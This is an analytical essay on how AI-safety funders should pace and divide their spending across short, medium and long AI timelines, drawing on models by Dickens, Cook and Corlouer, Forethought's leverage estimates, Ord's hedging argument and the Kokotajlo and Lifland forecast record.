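Suppose the funder spends some share of its endowment before the AI arrives, and the chance that AI goes well is the square root of that share. Spending a quarter then gives a 50% chance, and spending everything makes success certain. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend everything. If the good it can do afterward is proportional to the money it has left, it should spend only a third.

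An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave no value to leftover money, and the funder in it spent a much larger share of its endowment each decade, or under some conditions all of it at once. Dickens changed this assumption because he thought it made the question trivial, since a funder that can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged the same limitation in their model and suggested that it best fits a funder that has already set aside a sum for AI.

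Other differences between the models are harder to assess. The funder in Dickens's model decides only once a decade and can buy research instantly, whereas Cook and Corlouer's faces steeply diminishing returns within each year. Those steeply diminishing returns don't seem to explain why it starts spending early, because milder ones raised the best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's tests. Rising prices for influence, which Dickens left out, also favour early spending.

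The gap narrows when the inputs are uncertain. In November 2022, Cook ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random many times, to find a spending schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% after. The simulation used few samples, and it allowed for a warning period, without which the rates would probably have been higher. The best rates were still much closer to Dickens's 5% than to 35%. A very high rate is best only for a funder that is confident about both the date and the difficulty.

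Both sets of numbers are now largely out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field's money was growing by 20% a year, based on an estimate that effective altruism's wealth had reached $32.3 billion. More than half of that was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared the month after they published. The median of their shortest timeline was about eight years away, and the median of Dickens's shortest was ten years away. Neither model covered timelines nearly as short as those in the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues. If money became useless once AI could automate all white-collar work, that forecast would imply a roughly 30% to 60% chance of this happening each year, and a funder with log value should spend about that share of its endowment in the next year.

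### What a better forecast was worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines* (December 2022), Cook used both versions of the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting its timelines. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. He found the best schedule for each, then calculated how well that schedule would do if the other forecast were right.

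| Change of mind | Main model | Alternate model |
|---|---|---|
| From certain of medium to certain of short | Utility rises from 0.178 to 0.213 (20%) | Utility rises from 0.113 to 0.134 (18%) |
| From certain of short to certain of medium | Utility rises from 0.127 to 0.172 (35%) | Utility rises from 0.148 to 0.217 (45%) |

Cook's worked figures and analysis both show that the larger gain goes to a funder who was wrongly confident that AI was close. That funder had been planning to spend its money early and give up years of investment returns. A funder wrongly confident in medium timelines loses less, partly because even the medium schedule spends a lot in the first years. Cook's summary mistakenly reverses this result, giving the larger gain to the move to short timelines.

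This asymmetry is a reason to be careful about a complete pivot to short timelines. But Cook pointed out that the whole field was spending too slowly by the model's standards, so even people with medium timelines had reason to push for faster spending. Someone newly convinced of short timelines would also find many good projects that nobody had funded.

Cook found almost no gain from smaller changes of mind, whether the probability of the short forecast changed by less than ten percentage points or moved from 40% to 60% or back. The second change isn't trivial, since a slightly larger shift, from 25% to 50%, moves the median from 2033 to 2030.

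### Why small errors cost little

This result is to be expected if utility changes smoothly with the spending rate. The graph of utility is then flat at its peak, because any slope would mean that the funder could do better by changing the rate. Near the peak, the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

The same reasoning roughly fits Cook's figures. In the main model, a complete change of mind gained between 20% and 35%. A move from 40% to 60% is a fifth as large, so it should gain about one twenty-fifth as much, or around 1%.

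The table uses the patient-philanthropy formula to show how far the flat part extends for a funder with log value whose best spending rate is 10%. The middle column shows how much of its endowment the funder could lose and still do as well by spending the rest at the best rate as it would by keeping the full endowment and always spending at the wrong rate. The last column converts this into the approximate cost of spending at the wrong rate for one year with a $1 billion endowment.

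| Spending rate | Equivalent loss of endowment | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | $19 million |
| 8% | 2% | $2.3 million |
| 9% | 0.5% | $0.5 million |
| 10% | None | None |
| 12% | 2% | $1.8 million |
| 20% | 26% | $31 million |

A funder spending at 9% does not need an emergency board meeting. Changing the rate can easily cost more than half a million dollars if it means rushed hiring or cancelled grants, and the next forecast may reverse the change. A yearly review is enough for revisions of this size, even when new forecasts come out every quarter. But a funder that ignores five small revisions in the same direction may end up at 5% when it should be at 10%, so it should check its rate against its current beliefs, not just against what has changed since last quarter.

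The argument doesn't justify inaction after a large revision. If the best spending rate rose to 40% and the funder stayed at 10%, it would do as badly as if it had lost 47% of its endowment.

It also fails where the curve isn't smooth or has more than one peak. A programme with a fixed cost may have to close when the best plan changes. Cook noticed something similar in his main model, where a small rise in the probability of short timelines sometimes pushed spending much earlier. This is probably because an S-shaped success curve can make two very different schedules almost equally good. A funder in that position loses little by waiting, but if it does change its schedule, a small change may not be enough.

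### Models and estimates from 2026

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, returned to the question with a simpler model for his own donations. He would like to give the same amount every year until the AI arrives, because early donations have time to compound and late ones benefit from better information. If he knew the AI would arrive in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew it would arrive in ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half his money, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

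With a median timeline of seven years, the model's recommended giving is about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. The first-year rate is four times the highest rate in Dickens's 2021 model. The shorter timeline explains only part of the increase, since the rate would still be roughly 14% with a ten-year median. A bigger reason is probably that Dickens now assumes his money won't matter after AI arrives.

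Suppose short timelines mean that AI arrives in three years, medium in ten and long in twenty. Under this method, the example funder would give away 15.5% of its starting wealth in each of the first three years at the old probabilities of 30/40/30, and 20.7% at the new probabilities of 50/30/20. The evidence that leads the funder to move $20 million between programmes under log value would therefore also lead it to raise total spending in those years by a third.

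Dickens recommends recalculating before every donation, because each year that passes without the AI is evidence about when it will arrive. He left out investment returns, which he assumes are about 5% a year after inflation. A commenter considered this a serious omission, because funds that bet on AI might return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of outstanding returns are no reason to expect more, and are if anything weak evidence that future returns will be worse.

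In the patient-philanthropy formula, the return doesn't affect the spending rate if value is logarithmic. With an eta of 0.5 and returns of 50%, the funder should spend nothing unless d is above 25% a year. It should spend 10% a year if d is 30%, and 70% if d is 60%.

*Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) is a Forethought conversation about early-stage research in which MacAskill and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, argue for waiting to spend. They think that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow tenfold to a hundredfold. They would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI, rather than treat the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. Their reason is that AI workers could then do work that charities now struggle to hire people for. MacAskill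 worries that the argument fails if philanthropy can scale up only through slow real-world experience, and both think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would raise this to between 30% and 50%. Over the roughly three and a half years that remained, MacAskill's estimate works out to about 1.5% of the budget a year and Carol N's to 9% to 14%, so the old disagreement has returned with much shorter timelines.

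It also depends on the same question about leftover money. Carol N argues that a world in which AI gives away hundreds of billions of dollars may be one where humans have already lost control. Zvi thinks money will be far less useful by then because either humanity will have lost or funding will be abundant. But Carol N explains that MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. Someone with that view would still have a lot to spend money on after the danger of extinction has passed.

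Carol N's other main argument is that the returns that make one donor rich will make other donors rich too, because many future philanthropists hold shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the money in a field. If everyone's investments grow tenfold first, the same donor might have $10 billion in a field that spends $1 trillion a year, and would provide only 1%.

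*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) makes a similar case for giving early, but concedes that Anthropic could fail or that its employees might prefer other causes. The 2021 and 2022 models handled future donors poorly. Cook and Corlouer's model let funds grow only in proportion to their current size, though after preliminary tests they doubted that adding new funders would change much. New funders could matter a great deal in the log-value formula. If the field has $1 billion, confidently expects future gifts with a present value of another $1 billion, and should spend 10% of the total each year, it should spend $200 million this year, or 20% of what it now has.

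The best argument for waiting, apart from investment returns, is that donors learn. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expects to be considerably wiser in a year about where to give. The commenter had recently put money into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with restrictions on where the money can go, and now thinks the best opportunities are outside those restrictions. How much a donor has to learn to justify waiting depends on timelines. With investment returns of 5% and a 10% chance that money becomes useless within the year, next year's grants would have to do about 6% more good per dollar to match giving now, or about 36% more if the chance is 30%.

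## Expert judgements about which timelines to prepare for

A funder that knows how fast to spend still has to decide which scenarios to prepare for. That depends on how likely each scenario is and on the funder's leverage, meaning how much it could do to change the outcome. Delaney notes that people have paid far more attention to when AI will arrive than to which arrival dates would give them the most leverage. The few published estimates of leverage come from people who work on AI risk, who disagree about whether a short timeline raises or lowers it.

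### Two ways to improve the future

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill considered how much good a person or funder could do in each of their 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

They distinguish between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of preventing takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it saves. The value of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

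Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually consider only how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill add that a future without takeover may be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without it would be worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the chance by one percentage point then adds 0.4 to the expected value, and raising that future's value by one point adds 0.7.

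### How Taylor and MacAskill valued each scenario

They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in the chance of a near-best future, and that any of four failures would rule one out:

- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- A catastrophe other than AI takeover, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
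- Too few of the people in power have values that would lead to a very good future, even after careful reflection.
- People lock in their values too early, or groups with different values fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

For each failure, Taylor and MacAskill both guessed the chance of avoiding it, assuming no takeover and none of the failures listed above it. Multiplying each person's guesses together gives that person's estimate of the chance of a near-best future.

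| Chance of avoiding the failure | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or agreement | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
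| Product | 21% / 27% / 16% | 4.4% / 6.8% / 4.2% |

Forethought concluded that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. The 90% figure comes from an arithmetic error. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 16%, but the note gives 14%. With the correct product, the future is worth about 60–75% more on medium timelines than on long ones.

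Taylor's reasoning about concentration of power shows why the middle date, 2035, might be best. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. Together these give a 19% risk, and a possible Chinese lead adds 5 percentage points. By 2045 the American risk has fallen to about 2%, but China has a 50% chance of a decisive lead, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. Taylor's estimate of the total risk is lowest for 2035, when neither the American nor the Chinese risk is at its highest.

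However, concentration of power and other catastrophes account for little of the gap in the final estimates. On their own, they would make the 2035 future only 4–6% more valuable than the 2027 one. The rest of the gap comes from guesses about values and reflection, which are much harder to check. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. MacAskill also credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his numbers there, so the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent.

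Before the exercise, both expected the future to be better on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly because they had underestimated how much more likely China was to lead later. They put more weight on the idea that the value of the future varies between scenarios than on the numbers.

### A budget based on these estimates

The averages of the two sets of estimates are roughly 1 for short timelines, 1.4 for medium and 0.8 for long. Suppose the example funder, with probabilities of 50/30/20, can reduce takeover risk equally well in all three scenarios. With log value, it should divide its money in proportion to probability times leverage:

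- Short: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- Medium: 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42
- Long: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

This gives a split of about 46/39/15, compared with 50/30/20 if the three futures were equally valuable. Forethought's scenarios only roughly match the funder's, because Forethought uses single dates and the funder uses ranges.

Taylor's estimates alone give a 48/38/14 split, and MacAskill's give 43/40/17. Taylor thinks a near-best future is about four times as likely as MacAskill does, but this has little effect on the split, which depends only on the ratios between scenarios. A different ranking of the scenarios would have a larger effect. For example, if the short future were worth 1.4 and the medium one 1, the split would be 60/26/14.

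The estimates also have little effect on how much money the funder should move when its probabilities change. At the old probabilities of 30/40/30, its best split was 27/51/22, so after the new evidence it should move $19 million into the short programme instead of $20 million.

### Why workers should focus on short timelines and funders on medium ones

If the medium future is worth 1.4 times as much as the short one, work on short timelines has higher leverage only if it can reduce takeover risk by more than 1.4 times as much as work on medium timelines can. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Takeover risk is probably higher if AI comes early, so there is more of it to reduce, and fewer other people will have had time to help.

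Funders are in a different position because experienced people are likely to be scarcer than money on short timelines. With more time, funders can pay to set up new organisations and train researchers. Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to improve more gradually after a later start, which could leave a longer period when funders can pay for AI workers as capable as human researchers. A charity can run as many copies of such a worker as it can afford, without recruiting or training each one.

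This table shows how the best split changes with the funder's ability to reduce risk on short timelines. The 50/30/20 probabilities and the values of 1, 1.4 and 0.8 stay the same.

| Risk a dollar removes on short timelines, compared with medium and long | Best split |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 30/51/19 |
| The same | 46/39/15 |
| Twice as much | 63/27/10 |

The medium-timelines programme should get more money than the short-timelines one if a dollar spent on short timelines removes less than 84% as much risk as a dollar spent on medium timelines. Forethought doesn't estimate this ratio, so its advice to funders depends on a judgement that money is much less useful when there is little time to spend it.

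Part of the case for preparing for medium timelines is an argument for saving money. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. That growth helps a funder that keeps its money until the 2030s, but it has little bearing on whether to fund medium-timelines programmes today. By the 2030s, governments and other donors will also have had longer to respond, which leaves fewer neglected opportunities.

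Taylor and MacAskill also wrote the note when the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and it is now about one year away. They thought work on takeover had the highest leverage if AI arrived in two to ten years, with direct work best at the near end of that range. The range now starts at the end of 2028, so the original 2027 scenario may be too close even for researchers who are ready to start.

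Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover focus on AI timelines of around 2045. Society is more likely to avoid takeover on those timelines, so the improvements are more likely to matter. But they can't tell whether the improvements would be larger. Another two decades of research should reveal better opportunities, but people who know the leaders of today's AI companies may have little influence if a government project or a Chinese company is developing the AI by then.

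On their own, the better odds of survival on longer timelines justify only a modest shift toward preparing for them. If the chances of avoiding takeover were 60% on short timelines, 75% on medium and 85% on long, and the possible improvements were equally large on each, the best split among the three would be 43/32/24 instead of 50/30/20.

### A rival estimate based on a survey

Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey suggests the opposite. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) used its median answers to estimate that, compared with AI arriving from 2029 to 2036, work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. The survey asked a slightly different question, and tlevin warns that these numbers may be totally wrong.

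The argument for preparing for short timelines relies on reasoning from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the risks, and those who do can plan around known companies, technologies and political leaders. If it comes later, many more people will probably be working on the risks, and today's plans may no longer suit the circumstances.

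If the periods roughly match the funder's three scenarios, its best split under these ratios is 80/16/4. With eta at 0.5, the split would be 96/4/0, compared with 55/39/6 on Forethought's estimates. A funder that trusts both estimates equally could use the geometric mean of their ratios. With log value, that gives a split of about 65/27/8.

By tlevin's estimate, short timelines have three times the leverage of medium ones. By Forethought's, they have about 0.7 times as much if the scope to reduce risk is equal. These estimates differ by a factor of about four, while the news that raised the funder's probability of short timelines from 30% to 50% changed the odds of short against medium timelines by a factor of only 2.2. A funder could therefore learn more from a careful study of leverage than from another revised forecast.

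Forethought estimates the value of the future but not how much risk can be reduced, whereas tlevin's ratios are meant to cover leverage as a whole. An experienced researcher who could remove about four times as much risk on short timelines as on medium ones could therefore accept both estimates. Forethought and tlevin disagree mainly about funders, because Forethought doubts that money has the same advantage on short timelines.

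### Hedging against early AI and betting on it

In *Broad Timelines*, also published by Forethought, Ord thinks lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread probability widely. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. He warns politicians not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them or to wait until the experts agree. The experts probably won't agree until the AI is almost here, when there is only time for crude measures.

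Ord's advice to hedge against early arrival is mainly for governments, academics and civil society. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging heavily, and may even be betting that AI will come early. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

It is difficult to tell from a budget alone whether a funder is hedging or betting. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and has a median of 2038, which leaves about 30% for the years from then to 2038 and 50% for later. If leverage is equal across these periods and value is logarithmic in spending, a funder with these beliefs should split its money 20/30/50. With tlevin's leverage ratios, again matched only roughly to the periods, it should split it 56/28/16. An outsider would probably think the second split was a bet on early AI, but the funder thinks early AI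 is unlikely and spends 56% on it only because it estimates that money has more leverage there. The same 56% would be a bet if the funder thought leverage was equal.

Ord decided that the book was worth writing after allowing for a one in five chance that it would come too late. More generally, if a slow project would do k times as much good as the best quick alternative when finished in time, it is the better choice as long as the chance of AI arriving first is below 1 − 1/k. That limit is 50% for a project twice as good as the alternative and 90% for one ten times as good. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that if it takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time.

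He also accepts that work on AI safety may do more good now, while few others are doing it. If quick work is worth twice as much for this reason, a book with an 80% chance of being in time has to be 2.5 times as good as the alternative, instead of 1.25. With a 35% chance, the low end under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, it would have to be almost six times as good.

Planning for longer timelines also affects how people behave today. Ord advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, because others may be in charge by the time it matters. He would also avoid statements that could discredit the field if AI comes late. Tailoring a strategy closely to the next two years can therefore do harm even if most of the money could later be moved elsewhere.

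Ord's position had changed little when he gave an interview in July 2026. His median and 80% interval were about the same, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He accepted that a five-year project might lose half its expected value instead of a fifth, but thought a large enough payoff could easily make up for that. He said more clearly than before that the field needs somebody working on each plausible period, but that individuals don't each have to cover them all. The interview came before METR's estimate that AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, so we can't tell from it how Ord would respond to that estimate.

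### Delaney's case for each side

Delaney lists considerations for and against acting on short timelines, and on balance favours planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, that date is in early 2029, about a year before his median. In Ord's much broader forecast, it is around 2033, about five years before the median. People with broad timelines who follow this rule would therefore plan for a date much further before their median.

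Several of the considerations overlap with Forethought's and tlevin's, but Delaney adds two arguments that depend on how likely catastrophe is. If the overall risk is low, much of it probably lies in unusually short timelines, where society has little time to prepare, so someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should focus on those. But if catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in futures where AI arrives late, so it may be better to focus on making those futures go well.

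A logistic success curve, which Delaney mentions, can produce either result. On this S-shaped curve, the benefit of a small extra effort is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, so effort helps most when success is about 50% likely. If success is 80% likely on short timelines and 95% likely on long ones, the same effort does more than three times as much good on short timelines. If those chances are instead 5% and 40%, it does five times as much good on long timelines. Two people who agree on the date could therefore prepare for different scenarios because one is more optimistic about success.

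Other arguments for preparing for long timelines depend on who is acting. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Delaney also thinks that people who expect the Trump administration to ignore advice on AI safety may find policy work more promising after it leaves office. Someone with good access to current officials could reasonably conclude that policy work is more promising now.

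### When long-timeline work can wait

Delaney argues that it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. If so, how much to spend on short-timeline work now depends on how much long-timeline work would suffer from delay.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend now and will get another $100 million in 2030 if AI hasn't arrived. The funder thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving before then, and value is logarithmic in spending in each case. Let d be the value of a dollar spent on long-timeline work in 2030, relative to a dollar spent on it now. The funder should put $50 million × (1 − d) into long-timeline work now and spend the rest on short timelines.

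If long-timeline work loses nothing by waiting, d is 1 and all $100 million should go to short timelines. If it is useless unless it starts now, d is 0 and each scenario should get $50 million. Between these extremes, the option to switch later is a reason to favour short timelines, but long-timeline work still has value.

Delaney's exception is work in which each step depends on the one before, such as building a community or negotiating some international agreements. A community that grows by 20% a year will be about half as large at any later date if it starts four years late. With d at about one half, the funder should spend $25 million on it now. By contrast, a research report that three people could write at any time may be better if they wait until they know more about the technology.

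Switching strategy later is easier if people can move to the new work along with the funding. Forethought points out that work on short timelines can build a research community that turns to other problems if AI takes longer. Some long-term investments are similarly flexible. tlevin notes that a master's degree remains useful across a wide range of later dates, whereas researchers preparing for a distant scenario have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

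### Should individuals plan for one date?

simeon_c advises individuals and even organisations to plan for a single date and leave large funders to cover the whole distribution of timelines. tlevin gives a career example that tests this advice.

Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective from when they finish until the end of 2036. If they plan for transformative AI at the end of 2033, they can work seven years without the degree or five with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two options are equally good.

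tlevin then considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of these may come before or after the AI itself. Greenblatt endorsed an estimate of roughly 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. The student would miss the 15% but gain 40% of the 45%, which is 18%, so the degree wins. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage, however, the student loses 45 to gain 18. The degree stops being worthwhile once early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work.

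A student may therefore have to make a single career choice, but can do so without settling on a single date. A date is a useful deadline once the student has chosen, but it leaves out most of what determines the choice. Considering the whole distribution of possible dates also takes little effort here, since the calculation is only a few lines long.

Organisations can face the same problem. Suppose a small policy group can achieve 100 units of good if it prepares for the right scenario and 20 if it prepares for the wrong one. A compromise plan that achieves 50 in either case is never best, because a specialised plan averages 60 even at equal odds. A compromise that achieves 65 is best only when each scenario has a probability between about 44% and 56%. simeon_c's advice to specialise is therefore sound for a group that can do only one thing well. An organisation that can afford two capable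 teams can divide its work much as a funder does.

The advice fails if everyone prepares for the most likely date. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, the current presidential term was almost as likely as the next one, but nobody would have been preparing for it if the whole field had targeted the next term. Delaney suggests that people specialise according to where they can help most, even if they all share the same forecast. People in AI companies and important government jobs would focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

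Someone still has to check whether these separate choices together cover the range of dates, and large funders are best placed to do it. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline. Without that analysis, the experts can only guess at the present balance. Ord suspects the field may already be betting on early AI, while tlevin thinks its allocation may be close to the leverage-weighted numbers.

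## How far timeline forecasts have moved, and what each rule would have done

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, have published their timelines for years, so it is possible to work out what a funder following either of them would have done. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to 2018. They define AGI as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

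### What changed their minds

In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the project loosely translates into a median of 2070. By early 2020 he had raised this to 40%, or a median of about 2050. That November he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Part of this twenty-year shift may come from forecasting a different event, because people could lose the ability to change the outcome before AI reaches expert level at everything. The Metaculus forecast from 2020 had a median of 2043.

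Kokotajlo's median dropped to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and stayed there for over two years. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real-world ability. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. That month Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had thought possible. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030.

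Lifland started with a much later median, 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines. He moved to 2050 in 2022 after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, then to 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two of these changes, though he thinks one came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He then moved back to 2033 because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down, and to 2035 because of a new model.

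### The 2026 forecasts use three milestones

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, but headline writers often confuse the different events being forecast. An automated coder replaces a company's software engineers. A company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. TED-AI covers all cognitive work, including work unrelated to AI.

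| Forecast made | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027, according to all authors | 35–65% before 2028 |

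The change from "AGI at the end of 2030" to "2027" compares the last column with the one before it. For TED-AI alone, the November range still implies a large change. If the forecast has the shape assumed below, its median is between mid-2027 and autumn 2028.

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report in November and also extrapolated several trends. Their extrapolation from the recent pace of progress gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the one from employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

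An assumption behind the forecasts has also changed. In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which earlier forecasts had not clearly assumed. A funder that expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore use a lower probability than the published one.

### Running both rules on the record

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year to divide between a short programme, which pays off if TED-AI arrives within five years, and a long programme, which pays off if it arrives later. One rule gives each programme a share equal to the probability of its scenario. The other puts everything into the short programme if arrival within five years is more than 50% likely, and everything into the long one otherwise.

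Medians alone don't give the chance of arrival within five years. A lognormal distribution for the waiting time, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fills the gap. If the median is m years away and the spread is 1.25, the chance is

Φ(ln(5/m) / 1.25),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve comes close to the 80% interval in Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast. It also nearly matches his chances of arrival by the end of the next presidential term and the one after, but it gives about 35% for the current term, where he gave 28%.

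The table treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does, and uses Lifland's previous median where he hadn't published a new one.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Chance within five years | Lifland's median | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 3% | Unknown | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 7% | Unknown | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 30% | Unknown | |
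| August 2021 | 2029 | 36% | 2060 | 5% |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 53% | 2050 | 9% |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 62% | 2038 | 20% |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 71% | 2032 | 37% |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 64% | 2031 | 43% |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 52% | 2035 | 30% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 51% | January 2035 | 32% |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 64% | About mid-2033 | 38% |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 79–94% | 35–65% before 2028 | 79–94% |

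The switching rule would have moved money less often than one might expect. A funder following Kokotajlo's forecasts would have moved all $100 million into the short programme in December 2022 and left it there. A funder following Lifland's would have made the same move sometime between April and November 2026.

Under the proportional rule, a funder that adjusted its split every time Kokotajlo stated a median from November 2020 on would have moved between $94 million and $109 million in total. The total is this high because some of the money would have moved out and later back. The funder would have moved about as much at once under the switching rule, but under the proportional rule both programmes would have stayed open throughout.

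The switching funder was also lucky. With a five-year window and a 50% threshold, it switches when the median forecast is five years away, whatever the spread. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was 4.9 years away, so a median about a month later would have sent all $100 million back to the long programme, and the money would have returned by April. In November 2025 he wrote "around 2030". If he meant the end of that year instead of the middle, the chance was 49% instead of 52%. That difference would have moved $3 million under the proportional rule and all $100 million under the switching rule.

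The spread affects the proportional rule more. With a spread of 0.8, the short programme's share would have risen from 21% in November 2020 to 81% in January 2025, rather than from 30% to 71%. Kokotajlo's uncertainty may well have had a different shape in 2020.

Much of that rise happened while Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027. Two years without TED-AI should normally push a median later. On the assumed curve, the wait alone would have moved his from mid-2027 to about the end of 2029 and left the chance of TED-AI within five years at about 51%. By keeping 2027, he was in effect reporting that AI had progressed faster than he expected. A funder that adjusted its budget only when the median year changed would have missed an 18-point rise.

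### Two colleagues on opposite sides of 50%

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland had just published a scenario together and were using the same models. Lifland's median was later, partly because he allowed for the possibility that the models were confused or left something out. This fairly ordinary difference in judgement puts Kokotajlo at 64% and Lifland at 43%. Under the switching rule, Kokotajlo would fund only the short programme and Lifland only the long one. Under the proportional rule, their shares would differ by 21 points. The gap had been 42 points in January 2024, when their medians were eleven years apart, and it was 22 points in November 2025 and 19 in January 2026.

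Suppose the right probability in April 2025 was halfway between theirs, at 53.5%. With an eta of 0.5, either proportional split achieves at least 99% of the best possible expected value, while funding only the short programme achieves 75% and funding only the long one achieves 66%. If returns didn't diminish, funding only the short programme would be best. The two proportional splits would achieve 95% and 93% of its value, and funding only the long programme would achieve 87%. The proportional rule therefore gains much more over funding a single programme when returns diminish than it loses to the best choice when they don't.

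If two equally large funders had followed the two men under the switching rule, the field's money would have been split 50/50 between the short and long programmes from December 2022 until at least April 2026. That is a reasonable hedge, but it depended on the two men disagreeing. When they converged in November 2026, both funders would have been in the short programme and nobody would have been funding the long one. With proportional shares, the short programme's share of the field's money would have risen from 51% to between 79% and 94%.

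### Work that can't restart quickly

These calculations assume that money takes effect as soon as it is moved. In practice, a funder that followed Lifland and the switching rule would have started building its short-timelines programme around November 2026. If hiring and setting up took a year, TED-AI would have a roughly 30% to 60% chance of arriving before the programme was ready. Under the proportional rule, the same funder would have been spending $20 million a year on short-timelines work by January 2024, and would have had a team that could expand.

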